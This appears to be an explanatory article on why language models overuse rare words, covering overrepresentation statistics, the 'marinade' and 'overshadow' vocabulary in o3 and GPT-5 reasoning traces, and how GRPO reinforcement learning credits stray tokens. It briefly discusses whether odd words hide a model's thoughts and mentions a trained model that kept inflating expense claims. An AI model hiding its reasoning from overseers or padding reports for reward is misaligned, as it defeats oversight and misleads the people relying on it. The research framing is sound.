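# Why language models overuse particular rare words, and how such a word can be traced through training

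## How a model chooses words, and how overuse is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes use an uncommon word far more often than people do. OpenAI's models o3 and GPT-5 write "marinade" in their private reasoning before they answer, and ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The best-known case is "delve", one of several words whose use in scientific English has spiked since 2022, according to Juzek's *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026).

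### Tokens, scores and sampling

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Frequent words usually have their own token, while a rare word often takes two or more. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which can be split into "cat" and "atonic". Blocking the first token to stop a model from writing "catatonic" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. When Paech and colleagues blocked 8,000 words and phrases this way, another model's grade for the writing quality of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell to 28 out of 100.

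At every step the model computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_v)

Here z_w is the score of token w, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

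Small changes in score matter because the formula exponentiates them. If training adds d to one token's score and leaves the rest alone, the token's odds against all the others grow by a factor of exp(d). One extra point raises a token's probability from 50% to 73%. A rare token's probability grows by nearly the full factor, because the sum at the bottom of the formula hardly changes. That factor is 2.7 for one point and about 240 for five and a half, so an increase of five and a half points takes a word from 0.5 occurrences per million tokens to about 120.

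With sampling, a word's frequency changes smoothly with its score. If a program always took the top-scoring token, a modest rise in a word's score would have no effect until the word outscored the alternatives in some context, and then the program would write it there every time. The choice between the two methods seems to matter little for lists of overused words. Juzek generated text by always taking the top-scoring token, repeated the work at three levels of randomness, and found nearly the same ranking among the 200 words the model used most (a rank correlation of at least 0.976).

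### Where the scores come from

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that some tokens score higher in a given context and others lower. It proceeds in stages that differ in whose words the model learns from. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage, and the institute has released the data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved at successive points in training).

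Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Olmo 3 is trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which come largely from crawled sources and include academic PDFs. At each position, it learns to give a higher probability to the token that actually follows. People wrote most of this text, but Juzek cites work that found machine-written text at scale on the English web, so newer crawls contain a smaller share of human writing. Because the model learns to predict real text, its word frequencies should end up close to those of that text if it is well trained. A word that appears at hundreds of times the human rate therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the cause is a later stage or an unusual part of the data.

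Olmo 3 then goes through mid-training on 100 billion tokens that the developers selected to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge. They deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces (the text a reasoning model writes before its answer). A further stage of training on long documents produces the base model, which can continue a text but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

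The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), still trains the model to predict the next token, but the text is now a request with a good reply, written by a person or another model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for this stage. Only 7,132 of them come from OpenAssistant, a collection that volunteers wrote. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues use synthetic examples with long traces. An assistant can thus pick up words that no person chose for it, because the model that wrote its examples already used them.

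In preference training, the model learns from comparisons. In the classic form, it writes several answers to the same request, human raters say which they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimisation, a shorter process that takes fixed pairs of a better and a worse answer (150,000 in the recipe above) and shifts probability from the worse to the better. Raters in the classic form write no text, so they influence vocabulary only through their choices, and Juzek points out that they reward more than correctness.

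In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own text. It writes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, each rollout gets a score, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring rollouts more likely. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes the version common for mathematics, in which the reward depends only on the final answer. A word that happens to appear in successful rollouts can therefore become more likely whether or not it helped.

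Developers do not always follow this order. One branch of Olmo 3, called RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to RL. Text generated in one stage can also be used as training data in another. OpenAI, for example, describes using rollouts from RL as examples for later SFT.

### The overrepresentation ratio

A chemistry answer may need "titration" in every other sentence, so frequency alone doesn't show that a model overuses a word. In *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "verbal tic" for an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the context needs. They ask for a comparison with human writing of similar purpose and audience.

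The usual measure of overuse is the overrepresentation ratio, which is a word's rate in the model's output divided by its rate in comparable human text. If a model writes a word 12 times in 100,000 tokens, or 120 times per million, and human writers use it 0.5 times per million tokens, the ratio is 120 / 0.5 = 240. Both rates need the same unit. English text has more tokens than words, so dividing a model's rate per token by a human rate per word makes the ratio too low.

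The ratio of 240 is uncertain because the human rate of 0.5 per million may rest on a single occurrence in a sample of two million words. A second sample of that size could easily contain two occurrences, which would halve the ratio, or none, which would leave it undefined. Kilgarriff, in *Simple maths for keywords*, a short methods paper from corpus linguistics, adds that even when no count is zero, a list sorted by ratio fills up with rare words. A ratio of ten often arises by chance when it compares ten occurrences with one, but it would be astonishing if it compared ten thousand per million with one thousand.

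Kilgarriff's remedy is to add a constant N to both rates before dividing. Three invented words show what the constant does:

| Word | Rate per million, text under study | Rate per million, reference text | Ratio, N = 1 | Ratio, N = 100 | Ratio, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obscurish | 10 | 0 | 11.0 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| middling | 200 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| common | 12,000 | 10,000 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

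Each value of N puts a different word at the top of the list, so choosing N also means choosing which kind of word to find. The word with the ratio of 240 would score 81 with N = 1 and 2.2 with N = 100.

The same thing happens with real data. Juzek gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of 100,000 English news sentences and compared the first 12 tokens of its continuations with those of the human second halves. "Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's continuations and in none of the human ones. Juzek adds 0.5 to each count, which gives a ratio of about 840. Adding 1 instead would give 422. "Emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in the model's text and 16 times in the human text. It ranks second by ratio, at roughly 310, although its absolute excess is twelve times as large. Juzek therefore also looks at absolute differences, and excludes from the ranking any word the model used fewer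 than 20 times.

In *Measuring Keyness*, Evert proposes computing a confidence interval for the ratio and reporting the end nearest to "no difference", which gives a more cautious figure. This also works when the human count is zero. The invented word occurs 12 times in 100,000 tokens of model text and once in two million tokens of human text, a ratio of 240. The lower end of the 95% interval is about 35, which is still heavy overuse.

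Such intervals assume that occurrences of a word are independent, but in running text they are not. A model's output becomes part of its context, so one use of a word can make another more likely. Kou and colleagues mention one mathematics solution from Olmo 3 that contains "wait" 36 times. If all 12 occurrences of the invented word came from one answer, they would be weak evidence of how often the model uses it in general. Evert therefore prefers to count the documents that contain a word. Juzek similarly counts a word at most once per continuation.

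### Which human text, and which words

The largest ratio in Paech and colleagues' tests was for "Elara", a name that Gemma 3 12B gave to characters in its stories 85,513 times as often as it appears in human text. The stories answered creative-writing prompts, but the human rate for single words came from wordfreq, a general list of word frequencies. Names of invented heroines are rare in general English, whoever writes it, so an unknown part of the ratio reflects the difference between fiction and other writing. For three-word phrases, the study used a closer match, stories from Reddit and books from Project Gutenberg, and the largest ratio was 1,192. Gemma almost certainly overuses "Elara", but comparing the two ratios does not show by how much, because one is for a name and the other is for a phrase.

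The page *thinking about keyness* in the manual of the corpus software WordSmith uses an apple to show that the result of a comparison depends on the reference chosen. Comparing an apple from the kitchen with the apples in a shop may show that it is sweeter than most, while comparing it with cars, carpets and elephants would mainly show that it is an apple.

The age of the human texts can also make a baseline unreliable. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) compares 18 models with human text from before ChatGPT, including emails from the energy company Enron and a collection of tweets. The models wrote between 0.5 and 26.7 em dashes per 1,000 words, depending on the model and the kind of text. The emails and tweets contain none, so the ratio of model to human use is undefined. Roongta and colleagues acknowledge that typography and the age of the texts may explain part of the gap.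 Juzek's half-sentences are about the best control available here, because the model and the journalist continue the same sentence on the same subject.

All of this assumes that the analyst chose the word before counting it, but analysts often choose a word because someone has already noticed it in a model's output. At OpenAI, a safety researcher had come across a few goblins and gremlins and asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. The 175% figure is a valid measure of the rise in "goblin", but it does not show how often at least one word rises that much between two releases. Among tens of thousands of words, a few probably will. Evert notes that a single analysis may compare hundreds of thousands of words. With 200,000 words, a test that wrongly flags one word in a thousand would flag about 200 whose frequencies do not differ.

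Evert's remedy is to widen the interval as the number of candidate words increases. If the invented word were one of 10,000 candidates, the cautious ratio would fall from 35 to about 8. A simpler safeguard is to find suspicious words in one batch of text and measure them in another, because a word picked for its high count will tend to be less frequent in a fresh sample.

A list fixed in advance avoids the problem but becomes outdated. Roongta and colleagues counted a set of well-known markers in emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat, and in all four genres the median model used "delve" no more than the human writers did. Because of those genres, and because the models date from years after the word became notorious, the result is weak evidence about scientific abstracts in 2023. But it does mean that an overrepresentation ratio measured for one model or genre can't be assumed to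 hold for another.

### First exposure and first use

The ratio describes a finished model, so finding where the overuse came from means going back through training. A word's "first appearance" there can mean first exposure or first use. First exposure is the earliest point at which the word occurs in the training text, and it can be found by searching the data in training order. First use is the earliest checkpoint at which the model produces the word at a measurable rate, and it can be found by sampling from successive checkpoints.

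Kou and colleagues tracked how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrote "wait", a word reasoning models use before they reconsider a step, at different stages of training. On a set of mathematics problems, the model wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training. RL-Zero later raised the rate to about 12.7. "Wait" is an ordinary English word, so the trillions of tokens of mostly crawled text used in training must have contained it almost from the start. The hundredfold rise after mid-training coincided with the arrival of reasoning traces in the data. Kou and colleagues date the change to a stage of training but do not trace it to particular documents.

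Softmax helps to explain such a gap. Each occurrence of a word in the training text raises its score only in similar contexts. A model may have been trained on countless dialogues containing "wait" and still give the word a tiny probability in the middle of an equation, where other tokens score higher. Raising that probability takes training text that uses "wait" in such contexts, or a reward for using it there. Something similar happened with the name Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's tendency to write about an Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data (used after the base model is trained). The name is old and common enough that it was almost certainly already in the pretraining data.

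A model can in principle write a word before it has ever read it, for example by joining the tokens "cat" and "atonic" into "catatonic". Softmax also never gives a token a probability of zero. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give each token a probability of roughly one in 100,000, or 10 per million. If people use a one-token word 0.5 times per million, this model would produce it at twenty times the human rate, even though its output would be gibberish. A word's first use is therefore only meaningful once the model writes readable text.

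Whether a word counts as absent also depends on the prompts and on the analyst's threshold. Kou and colleagues sampled solutions to mathematics problems; requests for dialogue might well have produced "wait" much earlier. They treat any rate below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, or 50 per million, as near-absence. That threshold suits a word that later reaches 4 or 12 per 1,000, but a rare word that humans use 0.5 times per million could appear at ninety times that rate and still count as absent.

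## The word "marinade" in the reasoning of o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI usually shows users only a summary of a reasoning trace, but in September 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published some of o3's raw traces (Andresen, *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, 2026). The words "marinade", "illusions", "overshadow", "disclaim", "parted" and "vantage" appeared repeatedly in these traces, often where they made no sense. One trace contains the string "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions".

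### Where the words appear, and how often

A forum user posted part of an o3 trace on a chemistry question from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The excerpt discusses the geometry of a ring-shaped molecule, switches to "Let's vantage illusions parted", and then returns to double bonds. The six words make up 36 of the excerpt's roughly 125 words, but "marinade" appears only once, in "Let's marinade". The user says that o3's traces on GPQA typically start out odd but readable and soon fill up with these words.

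GPT-5, which came out after o3, uses some of the same vocabulary. While working on a program that had to call a weaker model, it wrote "Now we also must ensure marinade:" and then named the model to call. Outside evaluators saw "marinade" many times in GPT-5's traces and could not work out what it meant. Another GPT-5 trace has "Now overshadow" and "Ear illusions" on lines of their own. In several places, that trace has only stray quotation marks where a word should be, which apparently doesn't happen in o3's traces.

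There is less evidence for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined 81 of its traces and again found "non-standard language", with limited evidence that there was less of it than in GPT-5. None of the published excerpts contains "marinade", though one mentions programs that may be invalid because of "code illusions".

The researchers who published the o3 traces found "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often in them as in web text from around 2017. If the word appeared 0.5 times per million tokens in the web text, a ratio of 60,000 would mean 30,000 times per million in the traces, or three tokens in every hundred. That rate is plausible, since the chemistry excerpt contains "overshadow" seven times in about 125 words. But the 60,000 figure is for the kind of task where the ratio was highest, and the rates varied a good deal between tasks.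 Web text also differs in genre from private notes on a science problem, though that could hardly explain such a large ratio.

The words were more common on GPQA than in the tests of deceptive behaviour, which were the study's focus and the source of most published examples. One forum user suspected that readers were seeing perhaps the strangest trace in a thousand, but withdrew the objection when others pointed to the measured rates. A co-author added that the study nearly always pairs hand-picked examples with randomly selected ones. The user's point about the tasks was still reasonable, because "overshadow" would look more like filler if it were also common in o3's work on simple school mathematics. Nobody in the discussion had a figure for that.

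### One phrase, a hundred times

Another forum user searched the published traces for the token " marinade" (the leading space is part of the token) and found it 114 times. In 100 of those cases, it ended the phrase "—they parted disclaim marinade".

All 100 come from a single trace. This is visible in the work of a third user, who replaced each odd word in seven of the traces with a letter to make patterns easier to see. In that one trace, the words "—they parted disclaim" occur 102 times. They are followed by "illusions" the first time, another "—they" the second time, and "marinade" the other 100 times. The phrase usually has "—they parted illusions" both before and after it.

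The 114 occurrences are therefore not independent, because each copy of the phrase in the context makes another more likely. If each copy led to another with a probability of 99%, the first would lead to 99 more on average, so a single unlikely event would produce an average of 100 occurrences. If the 100 occurrences count as one event, there are at most 15 independent events, and four of the other 14 occurrences are in the same trace.

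Other traces also contain loops, but of different words. In a trace about a coding task, the model repeats "illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions". The user who made the transcription noticed that short sequences from early in a trace come back later as parts of longer ones, and that the sequences differ from one trace to the next. This would be expected if the model copies from its own context, whereas a stock phrase learned in training should appear in the same form in every trace.

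Counting documents instead of occurrences, as Evert advises, gives a considerably different result. "Illusions", "overshadow", "disclaim" and "vantage" each appear in six of the seven transcribed o3 traces. "Marinade", which became the best-known example, appears only in the two traces with the long loops, as does "parted". Seven traces that researchers chose for publication are a poor basis for estimating rates, and "marinade" may well be more widespread in GPT-5.

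The odd words and the loops also seem to date from different stages of training. The same co-author reported that unusual terms start at a rate near zero and become much more common during the reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's abilities. Traces from the end of that stage, before OpenAI gave the model its safety training, already contain many odd usages, such as a capitalised "Myself" in the middle of a sentence, but repeated strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" are far rarer in them. The co-author was surprised to conclude that the safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, caused most of the repetition. OpenAI has released only a few traces from before the safety training, so outsiders can't check the comparison properly.

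### Attempts to find a meaning

Several people asked the models what these words meant. One user showed GPT-5 the sentence with "must ensure marinade", and GPT-5 said the word was shorthand for a hard requirement that has to be "baked into" the solution. This fits the sentence well, but a reader who had never seen the word used this way could infer it from "must ensure". A second user asked a similar question several times and got "must keep", "let this soak in" and a range of unrelated suggestions. Someone else showed o3 five of its odd words and got nothing useful.

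If "marinade" had a fixed private meaning that GPT-5 could report, its answers should have agreed. They didn't, so either the word has no such meaning or GPT-5 can't report it. The o3 study's co-author takes the second possibility seriously, because the reasoning trace and the answer are separate channels, and a model may use a word in its trace that it can't explain in its answer.

In one experiment, a user asked o3 to think about eight of its words, among them "marinade", "parted" and "illusions", until it had worked out what they meant. In its reasoning trace, o3 counts letters, looks for hidden initials, tries synonyms and considers a shift cipher. Partway through, it suggests that the phrase is nonsense, falls into a loop of the same words, repeats one sequence 14 times, adds "(lol)" and goes back to ciphers. It never connects the loop with the phrase it is examining. This is better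 evidence against a private code than the failed interviews, because o3 examined the words in its reasoning, where it also uses them. But it is only one trace, and a model may be able to use a word without being able to define it.

Another user asked o3 for a new kind of sudoku puzzle and scattered strings such as "marinade disclaim illusions" through the prompt. The visible summary of o3's reasoning did not mention them. When the user inserted other out-of-place words instead, including "glitch", "quantum", "syntax" and "buffer", o3's output mentioned them and treated them as a stylistic choice. The user suggested that words such as "marinade" work like padding tokens, which push the model's internal state in some simple direction and carry no meaning of their own.

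A second user repeated the test and could not confirm the contrast. Given the same "glitch" prompt, o3 did not comment on the strange wording and wrote only that the puzzle should have few given digits "for a more glitchy feel". The user then replaced the odd words with near-synonyms, such as "renounce" for "disclaim", "sauce" for "marinade" and "visions" for "illusions". If o3 ignored only its own special words, it should have commented on these replacements. It mentioned them only once, briefly and inaccurately, in a remark about "renouncing references", and otherwise carried on with the puzzle.

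The first result has more ordinary explanations. Models learn from a great deal of web text containing stray links and other debris, and ignoring nonsense is usually the right response. A puzzle with a glitch theme is also easier to imagine than one with a marinade theme. Both users read summaries, which may omit a remark in the raw trace, and neither reported repeating a prompt enough times to measure how much the responses vary. The test therefore provides hardly any evidence for padding tokens.

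### Whether the words follow grammar

If the words were padding, they should appear without regard to grammar, and forum users argued over whether they do. A critic pointed to sentences in the traces where the words are used normally. In one, "They disclaim:" introduces a quotation. Two others contain related forms, with something that "overshadows user instruction" in one and "disclaimers" that may be there to mislead the model in the other. The user who had proposed the padding idea replied that the related forms are not the odd tokens. In the models' vocabulary, " overshadow" is a single token, whereas " overshadows" is split into three (" overs", "had" and "ows"), so an oddity in one need not affect the other. The user was less sure about " disclaimers", which may contain the token " disclaim".

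The reply is correct about "overshadows", but it doesn't explain why the model used this uncommon word where "overrides" would have been more natural. If only the single token " overshadow" had become more likely, there would be no reason for its inflected form to appear where another verb fits better. The critic took this as a sign that the model favours the word and its meaning, and not just one entry in its vocabulary. A couple of examples aren't enough to establish this. A proper test would compare the rates of "overshadows", "disclaims" and "disclaimers" in the traces with their rates in human text.

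The critic found no inflected forms of "marinade" or "illusions" in the traces and accepted that these two words might be padding. But their use shows some grammar. "Marinade" stands where a noun belongs in GPT-5's "ensure marinade:" and where a verb belongs in o3's "Let's marinade". "Disclaim illusions of" something often makes rough sense as "deny" it, though "Let's vantage illusions parted" has no obvious reading.

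The user who proposed the padding idea later doubted it because the phrase that occurs 100 times keeps the same word order, which pure padding would hardly need. But copying from context preserves word order whether or not the words mean anything, so the loops aren't evidence for or against a meaning.

Andresen calls this kind of writing "Thinkish". The essay defines it as compressed and strange but still a language that a reader could in principle parse, a definition that Friedman (2026) shared with a linguists' mailing list in *"Thinkish" and "Neuralese"*. It fits the passages in which "disclaim" means something like "deny", but not the long loops, which compress nothing. The two main camps on the forum agree that the loops probably serve no useful function, but they disagree about the scattered single uses. The co-author believes these are sometimes meaningful, with senses that vary by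 context and are only close to the ordinary ones.

Several users proposed a direct test, which was to delete the words from a trace, or stop the model from writing them, then let it continue and see whether its answers got worse. Outsiders could not run this test because OpenAI did not let them adjust the scores of individual tokens in its reasoning models.

### Which models share the words

GPT-5's published traces share at least three odd words with o3's: "marinade", "illusions" and "overshadow". If two separate training runs had each settled on 50 odd words, picked at random from 20,000, the chance of three or more in common would be about 3 in 10,000. The assumption of random picks is too simple, because runs with the same tokens, similar data and similar rewards could favour the same words. Readers also recognised these three because they were looking for them. Some kind of inheritance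 is still the more likely explanation.

GPT-5 could have acquired o3's odd words in two ways. OpenAI may have built GPT-5 by further training o3 or a close relative of it. Or it may have started from another model and trained it on traces that o3 had written, in which case GPT-5 learned the words as it would any others in its training text. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said in a podcast that GPT-5 could in some way "be considered like o3.1", which forum users have read as support for both possibilities. A shared base model would not explain the words by itself, because they were almost absent before o3's reinforcement learning. Whatever GPT-5 took over must come from that stage or later.

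The o3 study did not find the words in gpt-oss-120B, the one relative of o3 that outsiders could examine internally, because OpenAI has released its weights. If OpenAI trained it on traces from its other reasoning models, as the co-author assumes, something must have removed the vocabulary along the way. Perhaps OpenAI filtered the traces, but this is a guess.

Users who have read many traces from other developers' models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini, Grok and Kimi, say they have not seen anything like it. DeepSeek's R1 rambles in its trace for the chemistry question above, but in ordinary English. The users' reports are impressions, not counts, and developers may have trained some of these models to keep their traces readable. So the absence of such vocabulary elsewhere doesn't show that o3's came from something peculiar to OpenAI's methods.

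*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* seemed for a while to provide a counterexample. It compared 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and Qwen's QwQ often produced unreadable traces, while Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. The unreadable text was a jumble of random words, fragments and non-English characters, without a small set of frequently repeated words like o3's. In April 2026, nostalgebraist's *r1 cot illegibility revisited* reran the R1 part on the same 100 GPQA questions, with three attempts at each, but used a different company to host the model. On the original host, GPT-4o had given 20% of the traces an illegibility score of 7 or more. On the new one, no trace scored above 5, and the share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%. The first host had probably set the model up badly. The original paper's author accepted the criticism of the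 R1 results and thought, without being sure, that the QwQ results were less affected.

### OpenAI's models of 2026

There appears to be no published count of "marinade" or the words that accompany it for any OpenAI model released in 2026. The available evidence is a few traces and some remarks about other oddities.

Two traces from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, contain none of these words, although a forum user found their clipped style similar to o3's. GPT-5.3-Codex, from early 2026, uses more words in non-Latin scripts. They make up 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Many are sensible substitutes for the English word, and words in these scripts become more frequent when the model gets stuck in a loop. A researcher who co-wrote the o3 study has also said that the traces of newer models in the GPT-5 line read much more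 like a friendly assistant, and suspects that OpenAI trained them to write that way.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Willison, 2026) quotes a GPT-5.5 trace that consists instead of terse notes on a web design task, most of which begin with "Need", as in "Need include keyboard support". None of the six words appears in it, but the excerpt is only a few lines long. Even at 1,000 occurrences per million tokens, about 2,000 times the assumed human rate for "overshadow", a word would be missing from about nine in ten passages of 100 tokens. These traces therefore don't rule out that the newer models still use "marinade" far more often than people do.

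## Why training for correct answers can reward meaningless words

Odd words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" became more common in o3's reasoning during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Nothing in that reward favoured these words, whereas a reward did favour ChatGPT's mentions of goblins.

### Five explanations

The forum post *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists possible causes of strange words in a model's reasoning trace and, for several of them, gives the expected effect of deleting the words.

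Training may reinforce some words by accident. If a model happens to use a word in a successful rollout, it may keep using that word. The forum user Jozdien, who wrote the study of illegible traces discussed above, supports a version of this idea in which the words have become slightly useful. Each extra token gives the model another pass through its network, and some reasoning may happen there whatever the token is. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the o3 study, strongly agreed.

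The words could also be a private shorthand. MattN, a commenter on the post, argues that the words in a trace can pass only limited information from one step of reasoning to the next, so training for success should push the model towards words that carry more information. Choosing among eight near-synonyms such as "firm", "robust" and "sound" could carry three bits. 1a3orn replies that English already uses the differences between these words to express shades of meaning, so a model would gain little by giving them a second, secret meaning.

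1a3orn also suggests that the words are filler that helps a model move on when it is stuck. Unlike a person, who can go for a walk, a model can only add more text, and a few hundred tokens of nonsense would separate it from a failed approach. In one o3 trace, the model repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", and returns to the question.

The words could also come from gradual drift, as when the language of an isolated island changes over centuries without becoming better suited to the island. Schoen's side of the later forum debate relies mostly on this kind of drift.

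Finally, a model may inherit the words from an earlier model. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes how companies run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful reasoning traces, and add them to a later model's training data. This could explain how GPT-5 got a word from o3, but it doesn't explain how o3 got the word.

| Explanation | If someone deleted the words | Other predictions |
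|---|---|---|
| Accidental reinforcement | Answers get slightly worse or stay the same | The words have little effect on the rest of the trace |
| Private shorthand | Answers get much worse | Word frequencies follow the same steep curve as in human languages |
| Filler that breaks a rut | Answers get somewhat worse | The words come in large blocks, and are rarer when the model can use tools |
| Drift of meaning | Answers get worse only where a word carries meaning | Making the model write ordinary English costs no accuracy |
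| Inheritance | Depends on what the words did in the earlier model | The words match those of the earlier model |

1a3orn does not discuss inheritance and gives no deletion test for drift, so those entries follow from the explanations themselves.

Two further causes considered in the post fit the evidence poorly. If o3 used odd words to hide its thoughts, those words should be most common in tests of its honesty, but "marinade" is more overrepresented on science puzzles (a ratio of 8,344) than on alignment tests (6,943). If the words came from interference between learned habits, they should not have become much more common during training, but they did.

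No one has published a deletion test on o3. The closest evidence comes from much smaller experiments. In one, researchers used reinforcement learning to teach a model a hidden rule for approving loan applications. When they made it answer without a reasoning trace, its accuracy fell only slightly. In another, a forum user trained a model to file expense claims, and it kept inflating them after the user deleted its reasoning. Training can therefore lead a model to write whole reasoning traces that its answers don't need. But both tasks are easy enough to do without reasoning, which is hardly true of graduate-level chemistry.

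Jozdien points out that removing the usual odd words from a trace makes the text unfamiliar to the model, which alone could make its answers worse. A small loss of accuracy would therefore be consistent with both accidental reinforcement and filler. As a control, replacing the odd words with an equal number of neutral ones would show whether the choice of word matters.

### How a successful rollout raises a word's score

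Accidental reinforcement is the easiest explanation to examine on paper, because the effect of an update follows from the softmax formula. The logarithm of a word's probability is

log p(w) = z_w − log Σ exp(z_v)

If training raises the score z_w by a tiny amount, the first term grows by that amount and the second by p(w) times that amount. The log-probability therefore grows at a rate of 1 − p(w). In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update after the model has written w changes the word's score by

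Δz_w = η · A · (1 − p(w))

Here η is the step size and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than expected. A token that the model already gave a probability of 99% gets one hundredth of the full update, while a word with a probability of 0.5 in a million gets almost all of it.

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, proved that a similar rule holds deeper in the network. Under mild assumptions, the size of the training signal from a token at any layer lies between two multiples of 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. They also ran experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as it learned to solve logic puzzles. Updating the model only on tokens with probabilities below 25% changed the probabilities of tokens above 75% more than updating it on those high-probability tokens directly. So a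 word can also become more or less likely as a side effect of updates on other words.

A large push does not by itself make a rare word more common, because the model seldom writes the word. Suppose every rollout had the same positive advantage. At a given position, the model would choose the word with probability p, which would raise the word's score in proportion to 1 − p. It would choose something else with probability 1 − p, which would lower the word's score in proportion to p. The average change is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0, because many tiny decreases offset the rare word's few large increases.

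What matters, then, is which rollouts contain the word. A common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compares several rollouts on the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in eight is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The advantages are:

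- correct rollout: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65
- each wrong rollout: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

GRPO gives every token in the correct rollout the same advantage of 2.65, including tokens that contributed nothing to the answer.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive a simple rule for whether training makes any feature of a rollout, such as a particular word, more or less likely. The direction depends on the share of correct rollouts that contain the feature minus the share of wrong rollouts that do. In a group of eight rollouts with one correct, if a stray word appears in the correct rollout and in two of the seven wrong ones, the difference is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71, and training makes the word more likely. If it appears only in the two wrong ones, the difference is −0.29, and training makes it less likely. If all eight contain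 it, the difference is zero, so this comparison no longer pushes a useless word down once it has spread to every rollout.

### From one update to a 60,000-fold rise

A word unrelated to success has a one-in-eight chance of landing in the correct rollout. Its average advantage is 1/8 × 2.65 − 7/8 × 0.38, which is zero apart from rounding. But individual advantages have a standard deviation of 1, because GRPO scales them that way. After n independent uses, the word's total advantage will typically be about √n away from zero. Among tens of thousands of rare words, some will rise and others will fall. People will notice only the ones that rise, because a rare word that becomes rarer is hard to spot.

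The highest ratio measured for "overshadow" in o3's traces, 60,000, corresponds to a log-probability gain of ln(60,000), or about 11. If one unit of advantage changes a word's log-probability by 0.01, a figure chosen only for illustration, then one use in the correct rollout adds 0.026, and 416 such uses would produce the whole gain if nothing lowered the word's probability along the way. By luck alone, the word would typically need about 1.2 million uses to move that far.

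A slight association with success makes the climb much faster. If 15% of the word's uses fall in the correct rollout instead of 12.5%, each use has an average advantage of 0.076, and about 14,600 uses are enough. This can happen even if the word doesn't help, because the model may write it more often when it reasons carefully, and careful reasoning solves more problems.

The process also accelerates, because a more likely word gets used more often. If each training step covers 8 million tokens, a word with a rate of 0.5 per million appears four times per step. At a constant rate, 14,600 uses would take more than 3,600 steps. If the rate grows with each gain, the same number takes only about 330 steps, and the word's frequency has not yet doubled halfway through them. Someone reading samples during training would see nothing unusual for a long time and then a sudden rise.

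The calculation assumes that the association lasts and that what the model learns in one context carries over to others. It shows that many small updates can produce a 60,000-fold rise, but not that o3's words arose this way.

### Stray words in real training runs

*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a real rollout with an advantage of 2.65, the same as in the example. The paper also used groups of eight rollouts, so the other seven must have failed. While working on a problem about a right-angled triangle, Qwen3-4B wrote a broken formula, fragments of Korean, the word "Daisy" and "You're absolutely right", then restated the problem and gave the correct answer, 100. Ordinary GRPO would have given "Daisy" as much credit as the steps that solved the problem.

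Such accidents are common. Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in rewarded rollouts from a smaller Qwen model during its first 50 training updates. Claude marked between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens in the rollouts from each checkpoint they analysed. But they don't report that any particular stray word became a habit, and frequent accidents don't by themselves show that the use of a word is growing.

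They also tested a remedy, which reduces the credit for a token in a successful rollout if the token was much less likely than the model's usual choices at that point. In the geometry rollout, it reduced the credit for "Daisy" but not for the valid steps. For the smaller model, the remedy raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 28.6% to 31.8%. Reducing the credit for randomly chosen tokens to the same extent gave 27.0%. So rewarding improbable tokens seems to lower accuracy, at least in models of this size.

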